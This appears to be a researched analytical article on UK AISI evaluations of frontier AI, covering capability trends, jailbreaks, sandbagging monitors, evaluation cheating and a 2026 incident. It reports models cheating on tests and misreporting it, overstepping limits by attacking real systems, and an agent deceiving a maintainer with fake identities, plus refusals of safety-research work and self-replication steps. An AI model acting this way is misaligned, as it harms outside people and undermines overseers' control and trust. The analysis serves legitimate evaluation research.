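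One chart is titled "AI models perform cyber tasks as well as technical non-experts", but AISI gives no scores for human non-experts, and its levels describe tasks, not people. AISI also defines the apprentice level inconsistently, as less than one year of experience in the list of milestones but one to three years in the glossary.

The report's best-known figure is that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months. To measure this, AISI borrowed a method from METR. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person. Testers then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%. If that length is L₀ at the start and doubles every T months, then after t months it is:

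L = L₀ × 2^(t/T)

With T = 8, it grows about 13-fold in 30 months. If a model could manage five-minute tasks in early 2023, its successor in mid-2025 would manage tasks of a little over an hour, which fits the range AISI reported.

The eight-month doubling refers to the length of the tasks, not the success rate, though the executive summary loosely describes it as a doubling of "performance". AISI called eight months an upper bound, and in February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months.

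The human times are a weak point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If experts overestimate the times for long tasks more than for short ones, models will seem to be progressing faster than they are.

Models did much worse on a cyber range. AISI published results for the first three of the range's nine flags. Models increasingly captured the first, a non-expert challenge, but rarely the second and third. AISI rated those two apprentice-level, the level at which the best models solved half of the standalone tasks. The range's flags may have been harder because each requires a sequence of actions.

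### Software and self-replication

The software tasks were clearly defined, while real software jobs are often less so. On tasks that would take a person more than an hour, the best models' success rate rose from almost zero to 42% in under two years.

AISI also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. Its benchmark, RepliBench, includes tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11.

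The average conceals large differences between the stages. The top scores were 80% for obtaining a model's weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for copying the model onto it and 70% for keeping access to it. A model that wanted to replicate would have to get through all four. Even if a single model had all the top scores, and success at one stage didn't affect the next, its chance would be roughly:

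0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 22%

This is only an illustration, since each score is an average over several tasks. The real chance would probably be much lower, because the tasks were simplified and a real attempt would also have to avoid detection. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

### Chemistry and biology

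AISI tested models on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. A model first beat the human experts in biology in early 2024, and in chemistry in the third quarter of that year. This fits the May 2024 results, in which three of the unnamed models did about as well as experts.

By 2025, the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts in biology. That is a relative figure, and the experts had scored only 38%, so the model's score was about:

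38% × 1.6 ≈ 61%

The model's lead is therefore 23 percentage points, though it still lost about two-fifths of the marks. In 2022, models scored 40% below the experts, which works out to a score of about 23%.

The experts scored low partly because AISI designed the questions to be difficult. The make-up of the group may also have contributed. Its members had PhDs or what AISI considered equivalent experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know little about laboratory technique, and AISI doesn't say how many policy specialists the group included. Even a good biologist knows some areas much better than others, so a model that beats the average expert across a whole question set might still do worse than the right specialist on any one question.

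The models' largest lead over experts was in troubleshooting, where the questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong. Experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or a little under 84%. By then, every frontier model AISI was testing beat the experts on these questions. AISI acknowledged that it was still working on how to check the language models that graded the answers.

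Some troubleshooting questions were the kind a novice would ask and came with photographs, for instance of bacterial colonies in a dish. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts on two of the three sets of these questions. The chart's title makes the broader claim that models can now give PhD-level advice from images.

Models did worse when they had to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. The best models always retrieved the correct DNA sequences when given their database keys, and they were getting better at working out which sequences to look for. But they struggled to complete a full design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still thought AI help might cut the work from weeks to days.

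AISI also asked models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink set out the method in *Long-Form Tasks*, noting that most evaluations of models as scientific assistants consisted of short questions. In the Trends Report, two grading models scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that it lacked something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check the scores, but didn't publish how many or how well they worked.

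### How much models help novices

In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are different from probabilities. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. If p₀ is the success rate of the internet group, an odds ratio of 4.7 implies that the success rate with a model is:

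p₁ = 4.7p₀ / (1 + 3.7p₀)

AISI didn't publish either group's success rate. The table shows what the same odds ratio would mean for three possible values:

| Success with the internet only | Success with a model | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". This treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, which is nearly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes the same mistake. It describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate on biology tests, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

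The effect in AISI's study was probably still large. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, even the bottom of the confidence interval would correspond to a 41% success rate for the group with a model.

Someone who can write a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out. On laboratory work itself, AISI reported only that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and no comparison with novices working without a model. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, since the most diligent novices may have both consulted the model more and worked more carefully. The government went further in its press release, claiming that models were helping non-experts with laboratory work that would "previously have been out of reach".

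*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from the same period, suggests the opposite. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a working laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

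Four of the 77 novices with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%, p = 0.059) and tended to get further through the other tasks. But heavier use of the models didn't significantly predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for that analysis. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, which is consistent with AISI's results on plasmids.

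So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The two studies suggest that models in 2025 helped novices much more with planning an experiment than with doing it.

### Safeguards

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the time that experts needed to find a jailbreak varied enormously:

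| Comparison | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The top row is the source of the report's claim that one system took 40 times as much effort to break as another. Both tests concerned biological misuse. For the older system, the expert found and exploited a weakness that was already public, and the attack worked 98% of the time. For the newer one, the expert had to invent an attack, which worked 89% of the time.

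The government's press release called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but that claim is based on only two systems. AISI didn't say whether they came from the same developer, and when it compared two recent models from different developers, it found a more than tenfold difference. Part of the 40-fold gap could therefore be a difference between companies rather than progress over time.

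The seven hours needed to find a universal jailbreak also give less protection than they may seem to, because whoever finds one can share it. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts, which is probably true of inventing an attack but not of copying one. Still, a developer can watch for an attack and fix the weakness once it is known, and a system with no publicly known jailbreak does keep out casual misuse.

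More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, the science test, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition run with Gray Swan AI. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that a system's resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into defending it. The difference in how well the same model resists biological and other harmful requests supports this, since developers have concentrated their defences on biology.

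### Sandbagging

All the capability results assume that models performed as well as they could. AISI confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when instructed to. Even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could do this subtly.

The institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests to check whether models deliberately underperformed without being prompted to. The monitor covered the models' outputs, including their chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It found no case of a model reasoning about intending to underperform. But in a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

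If the monitor caught every case, and the transcripts were a fair sample, this result would put a tight limit on how common such reasoning was. The largest rate p that is compatible with finding none, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

(1 − p)^2700 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.11%, or about one transcript in 900. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1%. AISI acknowledged that a model might go undetected if it underperformed without writing down its reasons.

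The institute had also tried deception probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. They worked well on small models. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both the probes and the monitors were less accurate, possibly because a deliberate failure is hard to tell from an unintended one.

Such a search may be less reassuring for newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening.

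### Persuasion and emotional support

In AISI's experiments, larger models were better at changing people's political views, and training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But people who used a chatbot to look into political issues learned about as much as people who searched the internet. In a separate survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. (The executive summary has "over a third", which is slightly too high.)

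### What the trend lines leave out

A line that follows the best score so far can never fall, so it hides cases where a newer model does worse than its predecessor, as well as the spread between the leading model and the rest. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a study from mid-2026, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. The lines for biology and hacking may also follow different models, so readers can't assume that any one system had all the abilities in the report.

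Picking the best score also favors lucky results. If ten equally good models take a test with a standard error of five points, the highest score will on average be nearly eight points above their true ability. This can't explain a rise from 10% to 50%, but it could produce a small step in a line on a chart.

The dates introduce an error in the other direction, which would make progress look slower than it was. AISI plotted each score at the model's original release date, but for some models from before 2025 it had tested a later, updated version. If a developer released a model in March and improved it in November, and AISI tested the November version, the chart would show that score in March, when the model was less capable.

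AISI kept the details of its riskier tasks secret to prevent misuse, which is reasonable. But it also left out simpler information, such as the number of hacking tasks at each level. If there were 25 apprentice tasks, as there were in July 2026, the standard error of a score near 50% could be as much as ten percentage points. AISI also didn't state whether it used the same scaffold for every model. If later models had better scaffolds, some of the improvement in scores came from the scaffolds rather than the models.

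Scaffolds can have a large effect on a model's performance. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and its success rate on a set of practice hacking tasks rose by 9.8 percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. AISI didn't improve the scaffold for every model, usually couldn't retrain models to bring out their abilities, and didn't give them as much computation as they could use. It therefore thought it had probably underestimated what the models could do.

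Later work supports that view for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the token limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which almost any attacker could afford. For models released in the year to mid-2026, task length grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

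Cheating could also have raised some scores, and the Trends Report doesn't estimate how many of its successes came from cheating. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in AISI's July 2026 study of cheating didn't admit to it when asked.

These problems are too small to cast doubt on the general direction. Scores rose by 40 points or more in hacking, software and self-replication, and the known errors mostly make models look weaker or progress slower. The exact rates are much less certain, especially the eight-month doubling time and the 40-fold difference in safeguards.

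### No second edition so far

AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said ministers would use the report to inform policy.

No second edition of the report had appeared by early December 2026. The AI Security Institute's list of posts up to late October doesn't include one, and on 2 December its website still directed readers to the first. The institute had instead published dozens of posts on narrower subjects. Several update the hacking results, but the institute has not published a comparable update of its chemistry and biology scores.

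## UK cyber tests of named models in 2026

The Trends Report plotted models along trend lines without naming them. In March 2026 the institute began publishing hacking results for named models, starting with a study of seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks it uses to test a whole attack. Over the next two months it published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the first two models to complete one of the ranges.

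### How the ranges work

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and the institutes also used it to test Kimi K3. The network's machines are in four separate sections. The model starts inside the network but without any passwords. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has to find weak points, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs a plant's machinery.

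AISI counts how many steps a model completes before it runs out of tokens and averages the count over several attempts. It also counts the attempts that reach the end. The steps form a chain, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 gets no credit for skills it might have shown at step 20. The count also doesn't show why a model stalled. AISI pointed out in July that the model may lack the hacking skill for that step or may be unable to keep following a long plan.

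Some steps also take much longer than others. The best single run in the March study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take an expert about six of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole range, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 450*. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose Opus 4.6 had the highest average in the study.) By those figures, an expert would average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes on each of the last ten. By April, AISI had raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

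With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

Both ranges are easier than a well-run company network. They have no defenders, no software that detects or blocks intruders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI also mention that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. A real intruder can't be sure that one exists.

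### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to find flaws in their own software. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

AISI had tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview before the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

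The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the attack but gives only a rough estimate of how often it would. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on standalone expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. That is an average over five attempts per task, a stricter measure than the one used in 2024, which counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the practitioner and expert tasks and 2.5 million on the two easier levels.

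The model failed to complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the control system, so the failure provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems if someone gave it access and told it to. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The evidence supports both statements, but it doesn't show how many real companies are as exposed as the simulated one, and the danger to the public depends heavily on that number.

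### GPT-5.5 and a stronger version of Mythos

A few weeks later AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5. The model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and averaged about 22 steps, level with Mythos Preview. It also got stuck in the office-network part of Cooling Tower.

By then the institute had 95 capture-the-flag tasks. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular had helped build the harder ones, which include exploiting memory flaws, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. The leading models had all been solving the easiest tasks since at least February, so those tasks no longer distinguished between them. At expert level, The Decoder reports average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

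AISI considered the gap between the top two models to be within the margin of error. All four scores are whole multiples of 1/105, which would be consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each. If so, GPT-5.5 led by three successful attempts out of 105, and the standard error of each score could be as large as ten points. Even its 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 would then be less certain, though the comparison is somewhat more reliable because both models took the same tasks. The 68.6% for Mythos Preview is lower than the 73% AISI published in April, and AISI may have repeated the test or changed the set of tasks.

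AISI saw GPT-5.5's result as a sign that hacking skill was growing as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Models from two developers scored similarly, which fits that explanation, but the scores could also be similar if both companies had trained hard on security tasks.

Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, so its safeguards mattered more. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including those that required the model to act in many steps. OpenAI then updated its defences several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so it remained unknown whether the public product still had the weakness.

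In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI also raised its count of GPT-5.5's completions of The Last Ones from two to three.

| Model | Expert tasks solved | Average steps on The Last Ones | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
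| Opus 4.6 | Not stated | 16 of 32 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 73%, later 68.6% | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | About 22 of 32 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The improvement from three completions to six is weak evidence by itself, because two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence because every other model had failed all ten of its attempts.

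Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the earlier version was internal and that Glasswing's members had received the stronger version on 7 April. AISI's April scores therefore understated the capabilities of the model those organisations were already using. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release.

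### The faster doubling time

In February 2026 AISI shortened the Trends Report's eight-month doubling time for hacking tasks to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If task length doubles every T months, it grows in a year by a factor of:

G = 2^(12/T)

Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. Over two years, a task length of one hour would grow to eight hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

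In May AISI compared this figure with its own estimate of the doubling time for software tasks, based on METR's data. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, made a separate estimate for hacking after testing ten security professionals, as The Decoder reported:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025, hacking | Since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
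| AISI, February 2026, hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI's estimate from METR's data, software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The estimate fell from eight months to 4.7 partly because the later one starts after the slower years. Lyptus's two figures differ in the same way. But results on three sets of tasks show fast progress since 2024, so the acceleration is unlikely to be an artifact of AISI's tests.

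The new figure tracks the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% in the Trends Report's chart. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI had found the same eight-month doubling time at both standards in November, so the stricter standard doesn't explain the change.

The estimate is based on few models, but no single model determines it. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year.

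The larger problem is that only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI had few human timings for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Both models were clearly above the 4.7-month trend, but the tasks were too short to measure how far above, because the models almost never failed. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

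### What a larger computing budget buys

AISI limited these tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models from different years, which means the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a task length in May.

In its March work with Irregular, AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings. If each added three points, for example, the score would rise by about 13. Each gain takes more tokens than the last, because every doubling adds as many tokens as the whole budget before it.

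More tokens help because longer tasks need more of them. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The number of tokens grew with human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this pattern, but it implies that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that fails one of them may only have run out of tokens.

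No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even a model capable of finishing it would probably not have done so in the March tests at 10 million tokens.

Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the task length for the best models from roughly two hours to 14. The longest task in May would take 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks tested. The figure is good evidence that the effect is large, but its exact size remains uncertain.

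AISI didn't convert the 60% steeper trend at the higher token limit into a doubling time. If the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens were 4.7 months, a 60% steeper slope would shorten it to about 2.9 months, and task length would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold. The 4.7-month and 60% figures come from different sets of models, so this calculation only illustrates the scale of the effect, but it shows that a doubling time is hard to interpret without knowing the token limit.

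Whether attackers would pay for so many tokens depends on the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, a model that finished in three attempts out of ten would cost about $280 per completed attack, for work that would take an expert 20 hours.

Larger token budgets don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking by running an exploit. Larger budgets therefore probably help more in hacking than in many other subjects that the institutes test.

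### Cheating in the tests

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI defined cheating as any attempt to reach the goal through a shortcut that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

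Some models searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked machines outside the exercise, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the flag. AISI gives models internet access in such tests because a human attacker would have it. It also switches off the developers' filters against hacking.

Another language model read the record of each attempt and flagged suspected cheating. AISI adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand. The Decoder lists the results:

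| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 attempts, which matches five attempts at each of 95 tasks. A model that cheats on a task once will probably cheat on it again, so the ranking is less certain than 475 independent attempts would make it. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be too large to explain by chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought training methods had a large influence.

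These rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no published score that counted cheating as success. GPT-5.4's results therefore don't need a 14-point deduction. Its overall score would have been 14 points too high if the reviewers had missed all 67 cases and the model would otherwise have failed every one of those attempts. The error on expert tasks alone could be larger, because the model may cheat more often on tasks it can't solve properly.

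Strict marking can understate a model's ability, because a model that is failed for cheating might also have been able to solve the task properly. In hacking, cheating is also sometimes hard to distinguish from skill, since a real attacker would accept any route that worked. Clark notes that in the March range study, models occasionally made progress in ways the designers hadn't anticipated.

In one test, UK AISI had set up a task wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI also disclosed that agents in another of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations later that month.

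Asking the models about their behaviour didn't reliably expose cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and some explained a forbidden action as an allowed one, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their chain of thought often didn't mention the cheating. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classified as cheating. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The missing reasoning also weakens the Trends Report's finding on sandbagging, because the search for sandbagging relied partly on models writing down their intention to underperform.

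Careful checking takes time, which testers have little of before a release. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How large was the Mythos jump?

AISI's tests show that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but the longest standalone tasks were too easy to measure by how much. In June, Epoch AI built a single index from about 15 hacking benchmarks, including newer ones that the best models were still far from completing. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview released to Glasswing's members was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

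Epoch AI also explained why some people had thought the two models were equal. Several early comparisons, including AISI's first, used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder exploit-writing tests, the released version of Mythos Preview was clearly ahead.

The review isn't fully independent of AISI's work, because the index includes the institute's capture-the-flag scores and its results on The Last Ones. The index leaves out Mythos Preview's completions of Cooling Tower, for which AISI gave no average number of steps. But much of the estimated jump came from tests built by other organisations, such as ExploitBench, and these support AISI's conclusion that the improvement was real.

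The evidence supports a jump in capability only for exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in discovering new ones. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

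AISI's tests can't settle that question, because each task contains a weakness that was put there deliberately. Models have to find the weakness as well as exploit it, but this is different from searching a large, heavily checked program that may contain no serious flaw.

### Tests closer to real systems

By July, four publicly released closed models and the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones. AISI lists no other post up to late October devoted to measuring the hacking ability of a single named closed model, though it continued to study how such models behave.

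AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which the institute's engineers had frontier models look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud platform. The exercise was more realistic than another simulation, but it involved only one organisation, whose staff had given the models access.

In April, AISI warned that undefended cyber ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time response to intrusions.

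## UK findings on how models behave when given freedom to act

The cyber tests measured what models could do when testers told them to attack a target. Since 2025 the UK institute has also published tests of what models tend to do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. Researchers call this tendency a model's propensity. It is part of alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend and stays within the limits they set.

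Propensity is harder to test than ability. If a model breaks into a test network once, without cheating, it has the ability. But a model that behaves well in a thousand scenarios may still misbehave in one the testers didn't think of, and any misbehavior they do see may occur only because the scenario was strange.

A model may also notice that it is in a test, as a few did in the institute's search for sandbagging, and this can bias the result in either direction. If it suspects that someone is checking its conduct (evaluation awareness), it may behave better than it would in real use. If it thinks the people and computers it interacts with are simulated (simulation awareness), it may do things it would otherwise avoid, because nobody would get hurt.

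### Tests of whether models sabotage safety research

AI companies use their own models to help with safety research. A model that undermined this work could make later models less safe, possibly without anyone noticing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company and could undermine the research.

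The institute published its first results in November 2025, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, but models refused some of the work. A refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher can see it and find help elsewhere.

The case study also examined whether models tended to distinguish tests from real use and whether they were able to. A model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one. UK AISI called the results encouraging initial evidence, but warned that the method might miss a sophisticated model that would attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

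In April 2026 the institute applied an expanded version to pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, describes two tests. The first gave the models opportunities for sabotage without prompting them to take any. The second placed each model partway through work in which sabotage was already under way, to see whether it would continue.

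The continuation test can reveal a weakness that rarely appears when a model starts afresh. It also resembles real use, since an agent may inherit work from an earlier session or another agent. But a model that continues sabotage wouldn't necessarily have started it, so the rates of continuing and starting sabotage measure different risks.

### The July 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared an existing cyber range with a new one and involved seven models and 122 runs. As in the institute's other cyber tests, the agents had internet access and ran without the developers' filters against hacking. In this test, they had internet access so that they could download tools.

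In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

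On the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents' conduct during the test.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Two equally prone models would differ by that much only about one time in 50 if the runs were independent, but these runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so one agent's misconduct may have led to some of the others'.

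The institute's set-up contributed to the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The prompt did not specifically tell agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

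In its published reasoning, the agent judged that the code-hosting site GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it appears to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

Other testers had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, whereas in the British test the connection was deliberate.

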